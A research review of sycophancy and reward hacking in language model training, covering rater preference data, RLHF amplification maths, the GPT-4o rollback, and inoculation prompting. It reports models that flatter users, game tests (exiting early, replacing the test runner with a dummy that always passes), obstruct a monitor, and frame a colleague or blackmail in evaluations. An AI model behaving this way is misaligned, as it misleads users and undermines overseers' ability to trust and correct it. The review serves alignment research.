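On this explanation, the trainer confuses praise with a verdict. A rater who likes the warm agreement about antibiotics has only approved of it, but the trainer takes the approval to mean that the reply was right. Any step in this explanation could fail. Raters might prefer corrections, the reward model might learn their respect for truth more than their liking for agreement, or training might stop before a small bias has grown.

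### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known early test, on models that developers have long since replaced. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features, and it was right on 71.3% of new pairs.

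Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply was preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. When a true reply contradicts the user, its truthfulness therefore offsets at least some of the penalty for disagreeing.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive agreement with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time, though this may partly reflect that the bare correction was less informative. The explained correction usually scored above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended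 to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

A larger analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong. It used a model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers who judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the reply that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

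| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three sets. Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate, since someone who makes a correct factual claim should be told so. The figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the most worrying, though in Community Alignment there is a slight preference against agreeing with such claims. These are raw differences, so the more agreeable reply may have won for some other reason.

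People may be more partial when the subject is their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or didn't. Those given the endorsing version rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Another 804 people read about somebody else's conflict and answered from that person's point of view, and they rated the endorsing replies higher by the same margin.

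*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no such preference among 1,500 participants who took advice on 30 kinds of decision. The advice came from a measurably sycophantic model, but on average it moved people away from their initial leanings because it also contained useful information. Perhaps people enjoy agreement more when a model evaluates their conduct than when it helps them choose. Raters sometimes favour agreement over truth, but how much depends heavily on who they are and what they are rating.

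### From a small preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training enlarges such a preference. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They considered training that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(new policy, old policy)

The second term is the penalty for drifting from the old policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures the drift, and β sets the weight of the penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse of this weight.) The policy that does best by this standard gives each reply y the probability

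π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the old policy, r(y) is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 62% of raters prefer the warm agreement about antibiotics to a correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreement scores higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. If the model starts by giving each reply half the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^4.9, or about 134. The share of agreeing replies rises from 50% to about 99%. The table gives the results for other preferences and other values of β, all starting from an even split.

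| Raters who prefer agreement | Score gap | Share after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | +0.49 | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| 56% | +0.24 | 56% | 62% | 92% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 38% | −0.49 | 38% | 27% | under 1% |

When β is 1, the model ends up with the same split as the raters, and smaller values of β exaggerate it. The top and bottom rows use the same training method, but in the bottom row the model almost stops agreeing because most raters preferred the correction. Whether learning from preferences makes a model sycophantic therefore depends on the comparisons, and optimization only strengthens the effect.

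A real prompt has many possible replies. Let p be the share of the old policy's replies that agree with the user's false belief. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight, w = e^(r/β), and then rescales. If the average weight is m₁ among agreeing replies and m₀ among the rest, the new share of agreeing replies is p × m₁ / Z, where Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. Subtracting the old share gives

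change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

If the model ever gives both kinds of reply, everything here except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so agreement increases exactly when agreeing replies have the larger average weight. Shapira and colleagues state more generally that training increases any behaviour that has a positive covariance with the weight across the old policy's replies.

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost never agrees with the false belief, and Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune. This inference holds only if optimization is weak. With the reward gap of 0.49 and β = 0.1, a model that agrees 1% of the time before optimization agrees 57% of the time afterward.

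When optimization is weak, w is roughly 1 + r/β, and whether agreement increases or decreases depends on the average rewards of the two groups. Shapira and colleagues trace this effect to raters' comparisons. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one, ln(P/(1 − P)), then average over all pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, weak optimization increases agreement exactly when that average is above zero. If the fit is only approximate, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on how poor the fit is.

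Even if raters choose agreement more often than correction, the average log-odds in favor of agreement can be negative. Suppose a model has one agreeing reply and ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreement to nine dull corrections by 60% to 40%, but prefer the tenth correction, a very clear one, by 98% to 2%. Over the ten pairs, raters choose the agreement about 54% of the time, yet the average log-odds is −0.02, so training makes agreement slightly less common. Strong optimization gives the most weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing replies with exceptional scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

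Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the models usually scored correction higher.

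They then had a model generate N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored better and less common on the others. This supports the arithmetic but doesn't test the earlier part of the explanation, because nobody traced the scores back to what the original raters had approved of.

Sharma and colleagues had also found effects in both directions. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise texts that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

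### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing is

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example with two replies, λ is 0.1 × ln(134), which is 0.49, exactly the raters' bias. The model then goes on agreeing half the time, because the penalty is designed to stop sycophancy from growing and not to remove what was already there.

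The penalty can be seen as correcting a false verdict, but the way its size is chosen is closer to the praise view. When many replies are possible, the size depends on which replies the old policy tends to give and how hard training optimizes, so the same false reply could need different penalties in different training runs. A trainer would also need to know which users are mistaken and which replies agree with them. A trainer who could reliably tell both might simply reward the corrections. Shapira and colleagues admit that any practical detector will make errors and that a model may learn to exploit them. They didn't train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

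### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company changed the model's standing instructions two days after completing the release and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

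The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The other changes included memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company noted that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

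OpenAI again treated approval as a measure of quality when it decided to release the update. A small group of users who tried it liked it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. No training method could have prevented that mistake, because people made it when they interpreted the results.

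This is the clearest practical case for the explanation, though it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither account compares models trained with and without the thumbs-up reward. The main reward had apparently discouraged sycophancy, so even here the problem came from the balance between rewards rather than from learning from feedback itself.

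### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy had not disappeared by late 2026, and researchers disagree about whether it was getting worse. Gubailovsky's Russian news report *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (2026) describes a Stanford retest of 50 well-known behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had almost disappeared, but three had become stronger, including agreeing with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic.

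The two may have measured different things. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that researchers use the same label for different behaviours and that results vary with the language, the topic and even whether a user writes "I believe" or "they believe". Its title refers to another difference, between the consumer app and the interface for programmers. One model may therefore have several rates of sycophancy. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users pushed back.

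Differences between models on the same test are more informative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invite inappropriate agreement and sent them to 14 models, most of which already had successors. The models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average rate was 34% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. All of these models came from developers who make wide use of human feedback, so this wide range suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal.

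### What raters are asked

One of those choices is how to word the question for raters. A trainer can ask which reply they prefer, which is more helpful, or which is more accurate, and may wrongly assume that the answers will be much the same.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested a similar assumption about rules. They showed people pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, and comments from an online forum. For the meals, one group said whether each had certain features, such as a high sugar content. The other group saw a school policy that prohibited those features and said whether each meal broke it. A meal with any of these features breaks the policy, so the two questions should give the same result.

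People who were asked about features gave answers that implied a violation more often than a second group, asked directly, found one. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what the pictures were for did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

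Models trained on the answers about features were also harsher than people who judged violations directly. Using the wrong kind of label reduced accuracy about as much as throwing away 50–95% of the training examples.

This experiment suggests that raters asked "does this reply break our honesty rule?" may be more lenient than raters asked "does this reply say anything false?", though nobody in it rated a chatbot. Like Cushman's findings, this is a reason to ask raters about truth separately.

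Sharma and colleagues showed that rewording the question can also change a reward model's judgments. When they added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, the replies it ranked highest were less sycophantic, even though its weights were the same.

An AI judge's instructions may also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for 20 attractive values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They used GRPO to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric and on an opposite rubric for each value.

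After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasized the values and 36.9% with their opposites. Agreement was higher with the rubrics that emphasized the values for all 20 values, and the average difference grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at the end. This is good evidence that training can amplify a bias in the instructions. The effect is far smaller than the rise from 50% to 99% in the worked example, which assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the two replies differ in nothing else the raters care about. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these values expecting them to encourage agreement. For 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions.

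Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training leads to more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own prompts, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that shares it. This fits the data from Chatbot Arena, whose users strongly preferred replies that agreed with invalid moral claims, and from Community Alignment, whose raters did not. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the replies.

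### How much the confusion explains

Treating approval as truth probably makes some models more sycophantic. It doesn't explain where the behaviour begins, and some of the sycophancy it seems to explain has other causes.

Models show some sycophancy before anyone has rated their replies. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from those that had only learned to predict text to the finished products. When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every text-prediction model moved towards B, and it moved further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from someone who admitted they were usually wrong. In ordinary text a professor's claim is good evidence, so this is hardly flattery.

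Yao and colleagues found a different origin for models' giving way in conversation: the training that follows text prediction. When a model answered correctly, they replied that they didn't think that was right, without giving a reason. Text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, while every further-trained version abandoned them more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, so these models were complying rather than weighing evidence.

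This seems to support the explanation, but some of the versions that gave way had been trained only to imitate example conversations, not yet on preferences. Approval could still have influenced them indirectly, because developers sometimes take example replies from models trained on ratings. Imitation alone may also be enough to make a model give way, if many of the examples show polite assistants accepting correction. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) had already found that instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow instructions, increased sycophancy in Google's PaLM models. The trained models would agree that a wrong sum was right even when they could otherwise identify it as wrong.

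Preference training appears to affect which questions a model gives in on more than how often it gives in. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from 30 lines of open models. In most lines, the models already followed users' moral opinions or gave in to pressure before instruction or preference training, and later stages strengthened this in some cases and weakened it in others. But which questions a finished model gave in on depended mostly on its own preference training. This fits Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which optimization can raise or lower agreement on each prompt, but only if the model already agrees some of the time.

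Sycophancy can also increase when no reward is involved. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph user profile before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found the largest increases with stored user profiles, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier training presumably made the models responsive to such profiles, but the immediate cause is the information in the prompt.

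Raters may also sincerely believe the false reply. The crowdworkers who judged replies to misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study didn't hold those misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. They had no internet access, and they made more mistakes on the harder misconceptions, as we would expect if they were trying to find the truth and failing. In such cases the rater has given a wrong verdict. Giving raters a search engine might help, though telling them to ignore their feelings wouldn't.

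Even perfectly accurate ratings could teach a model to agree with users whether or not they are right. Users are often right, and the best reply then often agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a set of comparisons with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. A model trained this way would resemble the CoinRun agent, and the remedy is similar. The training data need to include enough mistaken users and give higher rewards to replies that correct them.

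Finally, some users want reassurance. If a person who has just lost a job says that they did their best, a comforting reply may be what they want, and a thumbs-up records this accurately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count such agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the model that took their side, but it left them less willing to make up with someone they had quarrelled with. A trainer who rewards what users like has measured their preferences correctly, but still has to decide whether satisfying those preferences is good for the users.

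## Whether the meaning attached to a reward changes what a model learns from cheating

A penalty can change what people think they are doing when they break a rule. At day-care centres in Haifa, some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay after closing time. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) counted the late parents for four weeks and then introduced a fine for twelve weeks. Six centres charged the fine and four did not, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study. Lateness increased at the six centres and stayed higher after they dropped the fine.

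The usual explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarize, is that the fine became a price for the teacher's extra time and crowded out the social motives that had kept parents punctual. In Feinberg's terms, the fine had become a mere penalty.

If the fine had only made being late more expensive, lateness should have fallen. Similarly, in training, the same reward for the same cheat might teach a model different things depending on what the cheat seems to mean. A trainer's private reasons can't have this effect, but a reason written into the prompt can, because the model processes the prompt both when it replies and when the software adjusts its weights.

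### Asking for the cheat

Suppose a developer has a set of programming solutions written in good Python, all of which cheat on the tests. One problem asks for the smallest prime divisor of a number, and the visible test checks that the answer for 10 is 2. The cheating solution returns 2 for every number. The developer wants a model to learn the Python without the cheating, and could use *inoculation prompting*:

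1. Write an instruction that asks for the cheat, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
2. Add it to the training prompts, without changing the solutions.
3. Train the model on these prompts and solutions.
4. Remove the instruction, and give the model ordinary prompts from then on.

Two groups developed this method independently in 2025, and both tested it by training models to imitate example replies rather than by reinforcement learning. Their results are still relevant to rewards because, in the simplest case, a reward of 1 changes the weights exactly as imitating the rewarded reply would.

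Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used four tasks, each of which taught something useful together with something unwanted.

| Task | Useful skill | Unwanted behaviour | What the instruction says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | writing Python | passing only the visible test | pass only the visible test |
| Restaurant reviews | judging how positive a review is | scoring reviews higher if they mention ambiance | score those reviews higher |
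| Greatest common divisors | solving the problem | agreeing with the user | behave as if the user's solution is correct |
| Online arguments | writing persuasive replies | abuse | write a mean reply |

In all four cases, a well-chosen instruction reduced the unwanted behaviour without much harm to the skill. With two of the four programming instructions, the model Qwen 2 7B solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though it trained only on cheating solutions. It presumably learned Python syntax and the habit of following instructions from those solutions.

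Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began *Inoculation Prompting* with a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it afterwards, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably used French.

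Tan and colleagues then studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on examples of cheating, and on unpopular tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and all three produced some broad misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still wrote insecure code, cheated or professed odd tastes.

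The perfect-labels experiment had shown the reverse, because deleting an instruction to cheat made honest solutions increase cheating.

### Why a request might matter

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model can detect signs of bad intent in its training examples and change its general character to match. An instruction that asks for the behavior gives another explanation for it, so the examples no longer suggest bad intent. Quality-of-will theories take a similar view of people. Someone who cheats because the examiner asked for a demonstration has shown no contempt for the examination.

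Wichers and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. If a model already cheats when the prompt tells it to, it has little left to learn from examples of cheating. The update rule makes this precise. With an instruction i added to the prompt x, the REINFORCE update becomes

change in θ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x, i)

Even if the reply y, the reward r and the advantage r − b are the same as before, the gradient is different because the model's probability of giving that reply is different. Suppose a model has a single adjustable setting for whether it cheats, and cheats with probability p. An example of cheating pushes the setting up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.95 if the model would have cheated 5% of the time, but only 0.10 if the instruction had already raised that to 90%.

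In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, so an instruction to cheat gives it more cheats to learn from. But the instruction also makes the model cheat more often from the start, so training has less to change. Raising the rate of cheating from 5% to 99% increases its log-odds by 7.5, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases them by only 2.4. A smaller change to the weights has less effect on the model's behavior in other situations.

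The verdict view can also explain these results. If the request is for the smallest prime divisor, a program that returns 2 for every number is a bad answer, and a reward of 1 is false. If the request is for code that works only on the visible test, the same program is a good answer and the same reward is true. Wichers and colleagues describe their method similarly, as changing the instructions to fit the reward when changing the reward to fit the instructions is too hard. Their results therefore don't refute the verdict view, but they count against the idea that a given output with a given reward always teaches the same thing.

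But accurate verdicts can't be the whole explanation. Telling a model that it is malicious and evil limited the damage from training on insecure code, even though it doesn't make insecure code the right answer to a user who wanted working software.

The content of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues tried to limit the misalignment that comes from insecure code with a prompt mentioning that the model's code often contains a subtle error. This prompt worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, did not. Wichers and colleagues found that requests unrelated to cheating, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse than requests for the cheat.

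Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and compared this with how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases, which supports the simpler explanation, but the fifth case doesn't fit. None of the instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet several still protected it. They suspect that the model was just bad at following instructions at that point. Even so, those instructions can't have worked by leaving it less to learn, because they hadn't changed what it did before training.

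### Limits of the method

Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions had a much smaller effect than relevant ones, but they don't report that unrelated instructions had no effect. A model may learn to behave a certain way only when a particular phrase is present, whatever the phrase means. If researchers then test the model without that phrase, the behaviour will seem to have gone. Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may come from this difference between the training and test prompts.

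Small changes in wording can also matter. On the divisor problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In preliminary experiments on programming and online arguments, longer training weakened the protection. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

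The method also requires developers to know what to ask for. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites earlier work by Jose in which complex traits needed specific instructions. Developers may not know in advance which subtle fault their examples contain, so the method is less useful where they would most like to have it.

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a 2026 ICML paper, returned to greatest common divisors with a test that prevents models from learning a shortcut. It tried 16 instructions in two positions, with four training runs for each. Putting the instruction after the user's message reduced agreement with false answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by as much as 55.3 for one instruction. But the models properly corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of cases under every condition. They refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree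 while keeping the user's wrong result.

Wichers and colleagues had reported success on a similar task, but they counted how often a model confirmed a wrong answer, and tested its mathematics on questions where the user suggested no answer. A model could do well on both measures without correcting a user who was wrong. It may be enough for a model to stop cheating, but a model that stops agreeing with a user who believes antibiotics cure colds still needs to correct that belief.

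Inoculated behaviour can also come back. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on answers in the persona of Hitler and on obvious lies, in each case with an instruction that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well on ordinary questions but became broadly misaligned when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the new prompt was innocent or meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated during training on insecure code.

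Training a model on its own replies, or on replies that include reasoning, reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. Reinforcement learning usually involves both, so the effect may be smaller there.

### Cheating learned from rewards

Most of the evidence so far comes from imitation. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute studied models that learned to cheat from rewards. Anthropic had earlier reported that models that learned to cheat in its own training environments became broadly misaligned. Nobody outside Anthropic could examine those models or environments, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with four open models.

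The researchers gave the models hard programming problems and left three ways to cheat. One was to make the program exit with a success status before it reached the tests. In some runs, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In others, the prompt didn't mention them, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them.

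All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs with hints in the prompt. With the invented documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Broader misalignment was much less consistent, and most of it appeared in two tests. In one, the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that can detect misaligned models. In the other, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. The table shows the most misaligned runs with hints in the prompt and, of the runs with documents, all those in which the model learned to cheat.

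| Model | Where it learned of the cheats | Overall misalignment | Obstructs the monitor | Frames the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
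| Olmo 32B, run 2 | documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The model framed a colleague 65% of the time, which is alarming, but it obstructed the monitor only 4% of the time. Golechha and colleagues think a model becomes broadly misaligned when its view of itself changes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Open models may change in this way less often because they have a weaker sense of identity or don't see cheating as especially wrong. If so, the same reward for the same cheat could affect models differently, depending on what each had already learned about cheating.

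They also tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B, including one that asked the model to cheat, one that permitted it and one that forbade it. The model learned to cheat with all six, soonest when the prompt asked it to. The highest rates of obstructing the monitor and framing the colleague came from runs with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce such behavior. But each prompt had only one run, and the runs penalized the model for drifting from its original version, which may itself have reduced misalignment. The result is a good reason to test inoculation before relying on it, though it doesn't show that the method generally makes things worse.

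A second reinforcement-learning study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), found almost no misalignment for inoculation to prevent. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in a wide range of programming environments without telling them about the available cheats. Both models learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first. GPT-OSS also learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some new environments, including a chess task, but the models scored about the same as before training on tests of blackmail, sabotage and general character.

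Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to worsen the effect of cheating by telling the model, partway through training, that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. If models draw conclusions about themselves from what they do, cheating despite such a warning should be especially damaging. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, and the model's misalignment scores hardly changed. In the transcripts Yudelson and Ivanov read, the model never mentioned the warning.

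They suspect that the models had learned a collection of tricks and only a weak general drive to use them. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it when they imitated bad examples. However, nearly all the environments involved programming, and longer or better-tuned training might have had wider effects.

Jose and Stastny did find broad misalignment, and their experiment is the most useful for judging whether the meaning attached to a reward matters. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model had to cheat to pass. They ran the training five times without inoculation and five times with it, adding instructions such as one that called cheating "aligned behavior in this case". Models that learned to cheat without such instructions became more misaligned on a range of evaluations. Models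 given the instructions cheated just as much but scored about the same on those evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat.

They then gave the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents explaining that cheating helps developers find and fix faults in their tests. The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke well of cheating, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating replies more favourably. But after the same reinforcement learning, with no reassuring instruction in the prompt, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the runs without documents or inoculation.

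Invented documents of this kind can influence later training. Jose and Stastny showed this with roughly 19,000 other documents, in which models that cheat are consequentialists, meaning that they judge acts by their results. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often. Neither step alone had this effect. The new documents created a link between cheating and another trait, but the earlier documents could not break the link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned from ordinary text.

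There may have been too few documents, since a model reads far more text in its original training. Jose and Stastny also tested only one model and one set of problems. Still, the model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted what it learned from cheating.

### Penalties instead of permission

A developer who can detect cheating has more direct options than changing what the cheating means. *Steering RL Training* compares these options. It gave the small model Qwen3-4B difficult programming problems with a loophole: the model could pass without solving the problem by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests. The model almost never did this before training, but did it on about 79% of new problems afterward.

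*Steering RL Training* tried subtracting a penalty from the reward of each detected cheat and, separately, discarding detected cheats so that they didn't affect the update. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Treatment | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| None | about 79% |
| Penalty, perfect detector | about 0% |
| Discarding, perfect detector | 0.9% |
| Penalty, detector with 90% accuracy | 15% |
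| Penalty, detector that reads the model's internal activity | 0% |

With a perfect detector, both treatments also produced models that solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole. Discarding was slightly worse at preventing cheating because some replies solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests. The study didn't count these as cheating, so the software kept them, and replacing the tests became more common.

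Inoculation did less well. Some runs ended with little cheating, while in others the model learned to cheat almost every time. The instruction that best protected against cheating also harmed the model's programming ability the most. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a different model. All of its treatments brought cheating below 20%, and changing the prompt did so fastest, but only penalizing cheating and removing cheats from the earlier training examples fully preserved the model's ability to do the task.

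The failure of the 90% detector has a simple explanation. A program earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty for a detected cheat was 3.0. A cheat therefore earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if it didn't:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest program that failed the tests earned 0.5. The model failed most of these problems when it tried to solve them honestly, and cheating earned more than an honest failure, even after the penalty. With a penalty of 4.0, cheating would earn −0.10 on average, less than an honest failure. A larger penalty would also take more reward from honest programs that the detector flagged by mistake.

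Here the penalty changed only the model's incentives, so its meaning isn't needed to explain why it failed. The parents in Haifa, by contrast, were mostly punctual before there was a fine, so its cost alone can't explain why they were late more often after it was introduced.

These comparisons don't settle which method is better overall, because penalties and inoculation have partly different aims. A penalty is meant to stop the cheating. In reinforcement learning, inoculation lets the model cheat during training and is meant to keep the habit from spreading, either to ordinary prompts or to the model's wider character. *Steering RL Training* measured only the spread to ordinary prompts. Jose and Stastny measured wider misalignment, and inoculation did well on that measure. A developer with a reliable detector would have little reason to invite cheating, but reliable detectors are rare. *Designing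 Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a larger follow-up with ten runs of each kind, found that simple penalties based on realistic detectors gave only limited protection.

In 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking with a separate reward for honesty about its own answers. In this "confessions" training, the model answers as usual and then reports whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the report depends only on the report's honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The model often confessed to faults it had concealed in its answers, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

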